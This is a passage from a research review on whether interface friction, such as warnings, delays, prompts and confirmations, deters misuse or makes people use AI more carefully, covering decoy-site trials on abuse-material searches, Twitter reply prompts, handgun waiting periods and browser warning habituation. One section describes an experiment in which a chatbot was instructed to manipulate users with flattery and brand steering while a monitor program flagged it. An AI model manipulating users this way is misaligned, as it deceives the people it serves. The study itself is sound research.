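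*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026), the paper on the same experiment, compared several randomly assigned messages and found that all of them drew more clicks than a neutral one. But a person can open a help link and then search again, so clicks don't show whether the warnings stopped searches. Protect Children also surveyed more than 6,000 people who were looking for abuse material. Of those who had seen a warning, three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it, so that figure includes people who only thought about it.

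### Comparisons with people who saw no warning

Randomised trials can provide the comparison missing from the Pornhub data. Jeremy Prichard, a law professor, and his colleagues built a men's fitness website called GetFit and placed a fake advertisement for pornography on it. Visitors who clicked the advertisement did not know they were in an experiment. Software sent some straight to the entrance of the fake pornography site and showed others a warning first.

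*Effects of automated messages on internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2021) reports the first trial, which had 419 participants and advertised "barely legal" pornography as a lawful stand-in for abuse material. Of those who saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the site, compared with about 50% of those warned that police can trace IP addresses or that such pornography may be illegal. Warnings about harm to viewers or victims were less effective. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial with 474 men, which also tested messages encouraging people to seek help. Three quarters of the men who saw no message tried to enter, compared with 35% to 47% of those who saw a warning or a message encouraging them to seek help.

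Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues tested warnings against behaviour closer to a real offence in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (2022). Their fake site promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Of the 528 people who clicked the advertisement, 102 saw no warning, and 60% of them tried to enter. Another 177 read a warning that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and 43% tried to enter. The other 249 saw the same text with an animation of an arrest, and 38% tried to enter. The difference between the two warnings could easily have been due to chance.

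This trial recorded where people dropped out, which makes it possible to work out roughly whom the warning affected:

| Out of every 100 people | No warning | Text warning |
|---|---|---|
| Left at the warning | – | 45 |
| Left at the site's entrance, or never reached it | 40 | 12 |
| Tried to enter | 60 | 43 |

Forty-five people left at the warning, but it prevented only 17 entries, because most of the others would have turned back one page later anyway. If the 12 who left at the entrance after a warning would also have left without one, the warning removed 28 of the 40 people who were not going to enter (70%) and 17 of the 60 who were (28%), so it mostly turned away people who were undecided. An AI company could overstate a warning's effect in the same way if it counted everyone who left at the warning as a prevented misuse. In this trial, that method would have given more than two and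 a half times the actual effect.

The participants had all clicked an advertisement on a fitness site, so probably few of them had set out that day to find such material. The researchers also did not know whether those who left found similar material elsewhere.

For six weeks in early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt meant to reduce offensive replies. When a classifier judged that a user's reply to someone else looked offensive, half of the users saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review it first. They could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, compared 219,052 users and found that those in the prompted half sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies. Their total number of replies did not fall, so the prompt does not seem to have discouraged ordinary conversation.

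Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. Editing often achieved little. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 became less offensive, but 23 didn't really change, 18 only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks, and three got worse. The prompts had some lasting benefit, as 12.9% fewer people in the prompted half than in the unprompted half went on to write a fifth offensive reply during the trial. Prompted users also received a slightly smaller share of offensive answers from other people, 2.9% against 3.1% for unprompted users.

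### Do longer waits work?

Handgun waiting periods interrupt people for much longer than the Twitter prompt, which a user could dismiss in a second. Many American states have made buyers wait, typically for two to seven days, before they could take a gun home. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, studied every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared the change in deaths in states that adopted waiting periods with the change in other states over the same years, adjusting for factors such as poverty, income and alcohol consumption. Waiting periods were associated with 17% fewer gun homicides, or about 36 fewer a year in an average state. Gun suicides were 7% to 11% lower, but that result did not hold up when the researchers allowed for each state's own long-term trend.

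A state might adopt a waiting period when violence is about to fall for other reasons. To reduce this problem, Luca and colleagues looked separately at the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait from 1994 to 1998 on 19 states that had not chosen one. They again found 17% fewer gun homicides. The Act also required background checks, so the researchers had to separate the two effects statistically. Homicides by other means did not rise significantly, which suggests that people who had to wait for a gun did not use another weapon instead.

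A later analysis casts doubt on the main result, a 17% fall in gun homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effect of waiting periods from the fifth year after a law begins. Its central estimate is a 1% fall in gun homicides, with a 95% interval from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes the 17% fall. For gun suicides, the central estimate is a 2% fall. Both intervals include no effect.

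Other researchers are more confident about the effect on suicide than on homicide. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of fewer firearm suicides, while *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes the evidence on homicides as limited. The handgun laws are therefore a weak basis for predicting how a wait would affect someone who wants to hurt another person. They are an even weaker basis for predicting the effect of a wait in an AI interface, because an AI user, unlike a gun buyer, can get the same thing from another supplier in seconds.

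### Impulsive and determined misuse

The table shows each result as the number of harmful acts or attempts that still happened with the friction for every 100 that would have happened without it.

| Study | Friction | Acts remaining out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prichard and colleagues, 2021 trial | Warning about police or the law | 68 |
| Prichard and colleagues, 2022 trial | Warning about the law | 63 to 72 |
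| Prichard and colleagues, 2024 trial | Deterrent message or offer of help | 47 to 63 |
| Scanlan and colleagues | Chatbot added to a warning | 80 to 85 |
| Katsaros and colleagues | Prompt to review a reply | 94 |
| Luca and colleagues | Wait for a handgun | 83 |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms* | Wait for a handgun | 99 |

The warnings worked best on men who had just clicked an advertisement and had little invested in what it led to. The Twitter prompt, shown to people already in an argument, had much less effect. The studies differ in too many other ways for the table to rank the types of friction, but the results fit the idea that interruptions stop people who are undecided but not those who are determined. In most of these studies, well over half of people went ahead despite the interruption.

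The Twitter trial suggests that frequent offenders are not necessarily more determined than occasional ones, and may be acting on impulse each time. When users saw their first prompt, those who would write five or more offensive replies during the trial cancelled 11% of the time, the same as those who wrote only one. On Pornhub, people's behaviour after several warnings was more informative. The share of searches that triggered a warning was slightly lower in the last quarter of a session than in the first if the session had seven or fewer warnings, but not if it had eight or more.

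A warning can provide evidence about a user's intent even if it doesn't stop them, because someone who repeats a request after a clear warning is probably not acting on a whim. Repeating the request is strong evidence of bad intent only when the request has no innocent explanation. Hardly anyone has a good reason to keep searching for abuse material, but someone testing the security of her own code has a good reason to dismiss the warning and ask again.

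Threats can also make some people behave worse. Whitman and colleagues found that threatening anti-piracy messages increased digital piracy among the men who viewed it most favourably (reported in The Next Web, 2024). If the same happened with an AI product, a threat could deter curious users but provoke those most committed to misuse.

The number of attempts stopped also doesn't show how much harm was prevented. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a service receives 900 impulsive attempts at misuse that would each do $10 of harm, and 100 determined ones that would each do $10,000. A warning that stops a third of the impulsive attempts prevents 30% of all misuse, but only $3,000 of about $1 million in harm. The warning may still be worth showing if it barely burdens other users. It is more valuable where the impulsive act itself does serious harm, as when someone in a rage makes a sexual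 image of a classmate.

### Time, fear or information

A warning might work by giving people time to cool off, by making them afraid that someone is watching, or by telling them something about the law that they did not know. The best design depends on which of these effects stops people. If it is the time to cool off, an AI company should impose a pause. If it is fear, users have to believe that the company knows who they are and might act on it. If it is the information, one clear sentence could be enough, without a wait.

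The usual argument for handgun waiting periods is that they give people time to cool off. Luca and colleagues cite a finding that domestic violence rises by 10% after the local football team loses a game it was expected to win, which suggests that some violent moods are brief. But the decoy-site warnings and the Twitter prompt worked without a compulsory wait, so a long pause is not always necessary. Katsaros and colleagues also predicted that prompted users would later delete fewer tweets because they would post fewer that they regretted, but deletions did not change. This result does not support the idea that the prompt saved people from regret, though the test could have missed an effect because it counted deletions of all tweets, and offensive replies were a small part of what people posted.

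There is better evidence that warnings work through fear. The message about tracing IP addresses worked well in the 2021 decoy trial, and some of the callers to Stop It Now thought they were on a watch list. On Ahmia, where users have more reason to feel anonymous, a message about harm drew the most clicks. That contrast is only suggestive, because the decoy trials counted people who stayed away from a site, while the Ahmia experiment counted clicks on a link to help, and a frightened person might leave without clicking.

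The 2021 trial comes closest to comparing warnings that frighten people with warnings that inform them. Compared with people who saw no warning, the odds of staying out were 2.64 times as high after the message about police tracing and 2.99 times as high after the message about illegality. These results are too close to rank the messages in a trial of this size. The messages also overlap in meaning, since telling people that something is a crime reminds them that they could be punished for it.

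The information in a warning can help only people who do not already have it. The law on "barely legal" pornography is confusing, so a warning may have taught some people something. Scanlan and colleagues thought that some of the angry messages to the chatbot showed that users did not understand even that child abuse material is illegal. A warning might inform a teenager who asks an AI system to undress a photograph of a classmate, but a professional fraudster who asks for a phishing email probably already knows that fraud is illegal.

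The 2024 trial suggests that fear is not the whole explanation, because offers of help also reduced entry. Any extra page might have put some people off, whatever it said, and in all three decoy trials the people who saw no warning also had one page fewer to get through. Epstein and Zankich (2022), in *The surprising power of a click requirement*, tried to separate the effect of a warning's content from that of the extra step. In a survey that asked 1,500 people about inappropriate behaviour, they varied the strength of a warning and whether people had to click to acknowledge it. People admitted to less after strong warnings than after weak ones, and having to click added to the effect of both. The survey measured disclosure rather than behaviour, but it suggests that the content and the click each matter.

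### Warnings inside AI products

AI companies have begun to use similar measures. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced steps to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), people who try to find abuse material through ChatGPT see a warning that explains the consequences and offers sources of support. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will also be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause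 an account after several such chats.

There appears to be no published test of whether a warning of this kind reduces harmful use of a generative AI product. Newsroom America reports performance figures alongside the ChatGPT warnings, but they are for a separate tool that detects abusive images. Experiments on prompts that help people better judge an AI's answers have a different purpose, so they don't show whether warnings reduce harmful use.

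The older results may not carry over, because Twitter's users could go ahead after the prompt, whereas ChatGPT is supposed to refuse a request for abuse material with or without a warning. The warning can still stop the person from rewording the request, coming back the next day or trying another tool. It could work through the pause, which gives people time to cool off, the prospect of a report, which frightens them, or the explanation, which informs them. If attempts fell after the launch, nobody could tell which part was responsible.

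OpenAI could test whether delay or fear of being reported deters people, without giving anyone harmful material. It could keep refusing every harmful request, but randomly vary whether a first violation leads to a 24-hour pause and whether the warning mentions reports to the authorities. It could then count how many accounts in each of the four groups tried again within a month, starting the count for paused accounts when the pause ends. A lower rate among paused accounts would suggest that the delay matters, although a pause is also a punishment and may frighten people. A lower rate among accounts whose warning mentioned reports would suggest that fear deters people.

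Such a trial would still miss people who moved to another service. OpenAI has joined Lantern, a programme in which technology companies share signals about child sexual abuse. These signals might reveal some of the accounts that reappear elsewhere, but not someone who had switched to an open-weight model on their own computer. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The number of warnings shown would be weak evidence of prevention unless the report also included a comparison group.

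## Does friction make people use AI more carefully?

Most experiments on friction in AI products test whether an obstacle makes ordinary users think harder before they accept an answer. The most direct test is to give people some wrong AI answers and count how many they accept. Many researchers instead measure how hard people worked, how much of their own text they remember, or whether the result feels like theirs. These measures are useful, but someone can work hard on a report and remember all of it, yet still miss the AI's mistake.

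### Early experiments

Cognitive forcing designs make users reason for themselves before they see or accept an AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard compared these designs with the usual remedy for overreliance, having the AI explain its answers. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, people did better with cognitive forcing than with explanations when a simulated AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions. But they disliked cognitive forcing, and it most helped those who already tended to think things through.

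That last result is a problem for designers, because friction may be least helpful to the people most likely to accept a wrong answer. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment with a similar result, in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

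In 2024, Collins and colleagues tried to apply friction only where users did not need the AI. Their quiz, the one with the second button, covered four topics and had 100 participants, who first answered five warm-up questions per topic. In the friction group of 53, the second button and the score comparison appeared only on topics where a person had outscored the model. In that group, 49 people outscored the model in mathematics, 42 in US foreign policy, 12 in computer science and none in biology.

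The friction group looked at fewer predictions in all four topics, including biology, but their accuracy was about the same. They got 46% right in foreign policy, compared with 40% without friction, and 66% in mathematics, compared with 67%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In mathematics there was little overreliance to reduce, since people without friction already did much better than the model, which was right only about 30% of the time.

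In biology, the model was right about 90% of the time, while participants in both groups averaged 67%. A careful user would therefore have consulted it more often, but the friction group consulted it less. Collins and colleagues suspect that people who had seen the model's poor scores in other topics assumed it was poor at biology too, or that the messages made them more confident in themselves. Lower use therefore does not necessarily mean that people are being more careful. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the extra click from the effect of the scores shown with it. One participant's stated reason for not clicking was "Being told the AI would mostly get it wrong".

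### Six ways to slow a chatbot

Chen and Gero compared a wider range of frictions. They asked 24 people to each write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on general topics that needed no research. Each person wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one with no AI and one with each of six frictions, then rated their sense of ownership of the text from 1 to 5.

| Condition | What the user had to do | Average ownership |
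|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Ask and read | 2.00 |
| Four keys | Hold down four keys to see the answer | 3.00 |
| Draft first | Write a tentative answer before the model replied | 3.04 |
| Timed view | Move a slider to see the answer for 15 seconds | 3.21 |
| One sentence | Work from replies of a single sentence | 3.38 |
| 20-word minimum | Write at least 20 words and get about half as many back | 3.92 |
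| Socratic questions | Work from questions, because the model gave no answers | 4.25 |
| No AI | Write unaided | 4.71 |

All six frictions increased workload, time and sense of ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot. Writing the paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot. The 20-word minimum added 3.41 minutes, more than doubling the time, and the Socratic questions added 2.96. On average, every friction made the task slower than writing with no AI, so a hurried user faced with one would do best to write a paragraph this short alone. One participant said "I just wrote it myself" about the timed view.

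After some arithmetic to clear their short-term memory, participants tried to reproduce what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 with the Socratic questions. Most of the other frictions helped too, but drafting first did not help significantly. Chen and Gero suggest this is because the model then supplied complete prose, which people could adopt with little further thought. In a separate test, participants picked out a sentence of their own from four options. Only the Socratic questions and the one-sentence replies significantly improved on the ordinary chatbot, and these were the designs that left people to put most of the text together themselves.

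People writing without AI scored highest on both ownership and recall, with recall at 0.88, so it is hard to credit the obstacles themselves. The frictions may have worked largely by removing some of the AI's help, in which case removing all of it would work better still. That would make sense for a student who needs to learn something, but not for someone who only needs a decent paragraph.

People can remember writing a sentence without having checked whether it is true. The experiment did not test whether people accept wrong answers, because the topics called for opinions and the researchers planted no errors.

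### How users got round the obstacles

Some participants met a constraint without doing the thinking it was meant to cause. Chen and Gero expected users to pad their prompts to reach 20 words, so they added a check against repetition. One participant still passed the check by adding long strings of repeated letters to otherwise ordinary requests. Another pasted the model's earlier replies into new prompts.

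Other changes were more ambiguous. When the answer vanished after 15 seconds or when they released the keys, people asked for shorter answers that they could take in at once. One asked for a paragraph, then for "a couple sentences". Shorter answers made the interface easier to use and may have been easier to check, but people asked for them to get around the time limit or the need to hold down the keys. When replies were limited to one sentence, people asked separately for a thesis, a claim, some evidence and an example. They sent about six prompts each, compared with two with the ordinary chatbot.

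The researchers had already discarded several designs that seemed merely obstructive, such as randomly alternating capital letters, making the text shake and replacing some nouns with symbols. They also dropped long waits, which they thought would feel like a punishment in a quick exchange of messages. The six frictions they tested were therefore among the more promising ones, but some still annoyed people. One participant complained about the 20-word minimum, saying it was "not a good trade-off" to give 100 words and get 50 back.

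Careful people may also use these workarounds, because a 20-word minimum blocks a precise nine-word prompt as well as a lazy one. The person who added repeated letters may have already written a clear request and seen no reason to make it longer.

### Paying to keep a prompt short

A gentler design lets users either put more thought into a prompt or do a tedious task before submitting it. Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, asked 29 people to write prompts for AI-generated short stories. Users who wrote fewer than 150 words had to hold down the submit button for up to 60 seconds or move a slider up and down up to 225 times, depending on the design. The requirement shrank in proportion to the length of the prompt, so someone who wrote 15 words had to hold the button for 54 seconds or move the slider 203 times.

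The median prompt grew from 15 words with a normal button to 35 with the held button and 49 with the slider. Ownership also rose, from about 28 on a 100-point scale to 41 with the held button and 47.5 with the slider. Frustration increased but stayed low, with medians of 1 for the normal button, 10 for the held button and 6 for the slider. Everyone used the normal button first, so some of the extra words may have come from practice.

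A minority of users accounted for much of the change. After first trying to submit with the held button, 12 of the 29 lengthened their prompts, typically by about 40 words. Another 16 did not change the length, and 15 of these had written fewer than 150 words, so they held the button down instead. In effect, Joshi and Vogel let people choose between writing more and holding the button, like the menus economists use for screening, and people chose differently. But a person who held the button may have been careless about the story, a slow typist, or satisfied with a short prompt.

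In a second experiment, with 30 new participants, the interface also suggested ways to expand the prompt whenever the user stopped typing. The median length rose to 155 words with the held button and 150.5 with the slider, just above the length at which the friction disappeared. Many people seem to have written until they reached that length. Ownership was no higher than in the first experiment. If a few hints can add 100 words to a prompt, its length depends more on the interface than on the person who wrote it.

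Some participants may have avoided the writing altogether. The researchers removed six of the original 35 people from the first experiment, either for technical problems or because they had typed so little that they had probably pasted their prompts. Outside an experiment, people could ask another chatbot to write the 150 words, and nobody would remove them.

### AI that raises objections

Counterarguments are a more targeted form of friction than delays or word counts because they point to a particular weakness. Chen and Gero's Socratic chatbot asked questions about the user's premises, such as "Have you considered...?" One participant found that the questions gave useful directions for critical thinking. Another had already settled on an argument and wanted evidence to support it, so the questions got in the way. A chatbot that only asks questions seems best suited to people who have not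 yet made up their minds.

The wording of the challenge also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that first proposed a plan they had to review. The study compared ways of making them engage with the plan. A design that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load, but users thought "what if" questions were more helpful.

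Both kinds of question are about the quality of the work. A company that wants to stop misuse would have its chatbot challenge the user's purpose instead, for example by asking why a security test is safe to run. A question about assumptions helps an honest user because it may reveal a mistake she would want to correct. A user who intends harm gets no such benefit from being asked about his purpose, and he already knows which answer the company wants. The results on assumptions therefore give little reason to expect questions about purpose to stop misuse.

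Objections can also come from a second program that monitors the chatbot. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one that appears as an animated dog in the user's browser and checks a chatbot's replies for signs of manipulation, such as flattery or an undue preference for a brand. They tested it on 150 people who used a chatbot to plan a trip and to research a work presentation. In both tasks, the researchers instructed the chatbot to steer users at set points.

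Participants in the control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. Those who saw a plain warning at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%, and those who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%. Two other groups learned about manipulative tactics in advance, one with a thinking task and one without. Only the group with the plain warning differed significantly from the control group.

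The difference between 53.7% and 63.0% was not statistically significant, so it does not show that the thinking task made the warning worse. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect in either direction. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a warning works better if people have to put effort into it.

The plain warning also changed behaviour without making people noticeably better at recognising manipulation. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one, and the groups did not differ significantly in how aware of manipulation they said they had been. They may have noticed the manipulation and not bothered to report it, or they may have trusted the dog's warning without judging the replies themselves. If so, they were relying on a second program instead of the first, which protects them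 only when the second program is right.

### Waiting compared with thinking

A delay gives people time to think, but they may use it for something else. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it is better to require people to think before they can use the AI. In the study, 398 people each wrote an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot from the start.

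A third group began with a chatbot that acted as a tutor and would not write text for them. They could switch to the ordinary chatbot once a classifier classified their draft as containing a position and at least one argument for it. Su and colleagues call this Engage-to-Unlock. A fourth group had the same two chatbots, but each person got access to the second after the same delay as someone in the third group, regardless of what they had written.

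The fourth group shows that waiting is a poor guide to whether people have thought. Sixty of its 94 members got access before they finished. Only 22 of these had met the standard required of the third group, and 16 of the other 38 had written nothing. Some may have seen no point in hurrying, since their writing had no effect on the timer. But a company that used a similar wait to select people who had thought about their request would have been wrong more often than right.

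After the essay, everyone judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Half of the passages misreported evidence or drew conclusions that did not follow from it. This comes close to a direct test of careful use, and the results were mixed:

| | Ordinary chatbot | Engage-to-Unlock | Timed access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent writing | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
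| Flawed passages both caught and correctly diagnosed | 38% | 44% | 45% |
| Correct diagnosis, once caught | 78% | 90% | 84% |

Overall accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. People who had to earn access noticed only about half of the flaws, as ordinary chatbot users did, but they were better at saying what was wrong once they had noticed a flaw. Across all the flawed passages, they correctly identified the problem in 44% of cases, compared with 38% for ordinary users, a difference that could have been due to chance.

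The clearest gain was in speed on the passages. The Engage-to-Unlock group spent almost five minutes longer than the ordinary chatbot group on the essay and almost five minutes less on the passages, so the total time was the same. Su and colleagues suggest that people who had worked through the sources themselves needed less time to judge other texts about them. The Engage-to-Unlock group was also faster than the timed group, which had spent about as long on the essay, so longer writing time alone does not explain the result. That comparison is weaker, though, because the researchers recruited the timed group later and a software fault kept 14 of its members from getting access.

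Engage-to-Unlock avoided some of the usual drawbacks of friction. People reported more effort than with the ordinary chatbot, but not significantly more frustration, and they felt no more interrupted. They sent more than twice as many prompts, yet text copied from the chatbot made up 27% of their essays on average, compared with 47% for users of the ordinary chatbot. Of the 98 people who unlocked the ordinary chatbot, 52 never sent it a prompt, apparently because the tutor had been enough for many of them.

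The best moment for friction may also depend on how much time people have. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhi and colleagues in which early access to a language model improved critical thinking under time pressure but could harm it when people had enough time. Delaying access could therefore improve the essay of a student who has enough time but worsen a hurried analyst's report.

### Helping users judge themselves

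Careful use also requires people to know when they need help and when they have made a mistake. More information from the AI does not necessarily help them notice either. *Explaining Too Much?* tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps people judge their own performance. Participants substantially overestimated their performance with or without the reasoning, whatever its format. Summaries of the reasoning increased trust without improving results. With one open-weight model that produced long-winded reasoning, showing all of it made people perform worse than showing only the answer.

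Prompts about the user's own work may be more useful. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) tested an interface designed to help users think about how they approach a task. People with the ordinary interface reported breaking the task into steps less than they usually would, with the average rating falling from 3.83 to 3.24. With the added support, it stayed at about 4. Ratings for setting goals, monitoring progress and evaluating the outcome did not differ clearly between the groups. The support seems to have preserved one good habit rather than made people more careful in general, and even the evidence for that is self-reported.

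A company can also show people how much they are leaving to the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people practised adding and multiplying fractions with an AI assistant, knowing that they would later take a test without it. Each person received feedback on their use of the assistant, a reward, both, or neither. The feedback reduced how much of the work people handed over. Unlike a locked screen or a button that must be held down, feedback leaves the answer as easy to get as before, so users have little to work around.

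### Careful people or careful behaviour?

These experiments mostly compare groups that differ only in the interface they used. They can show that friction changed how people work, but showing that it separates careful users from careless ones requires evidence of who was careful to begin with.

Making people more careful can conflict with screening them for care. Friction screens for care only if careful users get through more often than careless ones. Suppose an interface unlocks after a user writes down a reason for the request. If this makes careless users think, they will write good reasons and get through too. The more often that happens, the harder it is to tell from who passes which users were careful to begin with.

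Engage-to-Unlock shows how little a lenient check can do to separate careful users from careless ones. Of the 107 people who faced it, 98 passed. Suppose, for illustration, that 54 were careful and 53 careless, and that all nine who failed were careless. Careful people would then make up 55% of those who passed, up from about 50% of the whole group. This is the most favourable case, since some of the nine may have been slow writers or people who did not want the AI to write for them. A stricter check could separate the two groups better, but it would also turn away more people.

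Some evidence suggests that friction can reveal differences between people. In the Harvard experiments, people who already liked to think gained the most from cognitive forcing, so their results gave some information about their disposition. But the researchers could see this only because they knew which of the AI's suggestions were wrong. A company usually does not know which of its AI's answers are wrong. It could plant errors to see who catches them, but that would deceive its customers and sometimes harm them.

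The newer experiments are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, people's thinking style and familiarity with AI affected how likely they were to revise their opinion of the AI's response, but overreliance depended mainly on the design of the friction. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who are less easily fooled by misinformation flagged slightly more of the manipulative replies but followed the recommendations about as often as everyone else, so a company that used flagging to screen for resistance to manipulation would have chosen the wrong people.

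The same person can also look careful under one friction and impatient under another. The participant in Chen and Gero's study who praised the Socratic questions also called the 20-word minimum a bad trade-off and said the disappearing answers caused "more cognitive overload". A system that judged this person by a single friction would have reached opposite conclusions depending on which one it used.

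Another limitation is that the participants were paid to finish. All 24 people in Chen and Gero's study completed it for a $30 gift card, including those who found some of the frictions infuriating. But an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM expects that users of consumer products will typically abandon a system that makes them think, however much it improves their decisions. Sorting depends on who leaves, and these experiments were designed so that almost nobody would.

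Optional friction might reveal more about a user's motives than a compulsory delay does. Chen and Gero point to ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, which takes users through a problem step by step instead of giving the answer. Someone who turns it on has shown some wish to learn, but only if doing so brings no other reward. If a company gave Study Mode users access to more sensitive material, people who wanted the material would turn it on too.

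Friction that reliably made people more careful would still not keep harmful users out. If a question about assumptions helps an engineer find the flaw in an AI's plan for a patch, it could also help a criminal find the flaw in a plan for an intrusion. That side effect may be acceptable when the friction is meant to reduce overreliance, because most users are not criminals, but when it is meant to prevent misuse, a design that succeeds in making people careful could make the remaining attackers more competent.

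## What happens when the same prompt appears again and again?

Most participants in these experiments encountered each type of friction in a single session, but a developer who works with an AI agent all day may have to approve hundreds of commands. Habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated prompt, makes her attention to the first command a poor predictor of her attention to the hundredth. This is a particular problem for confirmations, which protect people only if someone reads them.

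Suppose one in 1,000 actions an agent proposes is harmful. A user who approves every action without reading is right 99.9% of the time but stops none of the harmful ones. A careful user who catches every harmful action but wrongly rejects 1% of the safe ones is right only 99% of the time.

Reading every prompt may not be worthwhile. If each takes ten seconds to check, 1,000 prompts take almost three hours, or about $83 of the user's time at $0.50 a minute. That is well worth spending to protect a customer database, but not a scratch file. The prompts for both can look much the same, though, and a user who has stopped reading because of the scratch-file prompts will approve the database one too.

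### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox during ordinary browsing. It reports how often people clicked through to the page anyway.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be a fake that steals passwords (phishing) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
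| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (an SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all the warnings about malicious software and phishing were correct, and most people heeded them. People ignored SSL warnings more, and those often came from harmless sites with a faulty setup. So users seem to dismiss the kinds of warnings that are often wrong.

The most common SSL error in Chrome, a certificate from an unknown issuer, made up 56% of the total. People clicked through it 82% of the time, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. They clicked through the rarer expired-certificate error 57% of the time and took longer. Akhawe and Felt thought this difference was a sign of fatigue, but they also noted that an expired certificate may surprise people more because it often appears on a site that used to work.

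Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates comes from how repeat visits were counted. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one suspicious site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. But Chrome's users also saw more warnings, so they had more opportunity to stop noticing them.

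Making a warning harder to dismiss did not clearly help. Chrome's warning about malicious software took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet people bypassed Chrome's more often. Firefox's SSL warning took three clicks to bypass, and 84% of users who made the first two also made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once, and that extra clicks rarely change their minds after that. Visual design had more effect. When Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to make the safe choice stand out, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

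Clicking through is also weak evidence that someone is careless or means harm. Firefox users on Linux, who are probably more technical than average, clicked through 35% of phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Firefox users on Windows. A company that treated dismissed warnings as a bad sign might flag many of its expert customers.

### What repetition does to attention

Browser logs don't record whether people looked at a warning before dismissing it. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used brain imaging and found that activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning.

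In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, a longer study, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eyes as they looked at repeated warnings. A participant's gaze came to rest on an image about nine times on the first day and about seven times by the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

The same researchers then tested whether people also stop obeying warnings. Every weekday for three weeks, they asked 102 students to install and rank three phone apps from an app store that the researchers secretly ran. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules,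 and they believed they could lose course credit for breaking them too often.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. By the end, those who always saw the same style of warning rejected only 55%. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so people can habituate to even a few prompts a day.

False alarms alone cannot explain this result, because more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The students may have learned that ignoring the warnings had no consequences, since the apps were safe. Users of an AI agent could learn the same thing if they repeatedly ignore its warnings and happen to avoid harm.

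People can become habituated even to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures in a web browser. Some had to dismiss 14 routine messages about their score before a security warning appeared, while others saw the warning after their first picture. When the warning was a request for the user's location, which looked much like the score messages, about 25% of people accepted it without the routine messages and 46% accepted it after them. Acceptance did not rise in this way for warnings that looked quite different. To check that people were not just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a duck instead of a warning, and people responded to it no faster after 14 messages than after none.

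### Agents that ask permission

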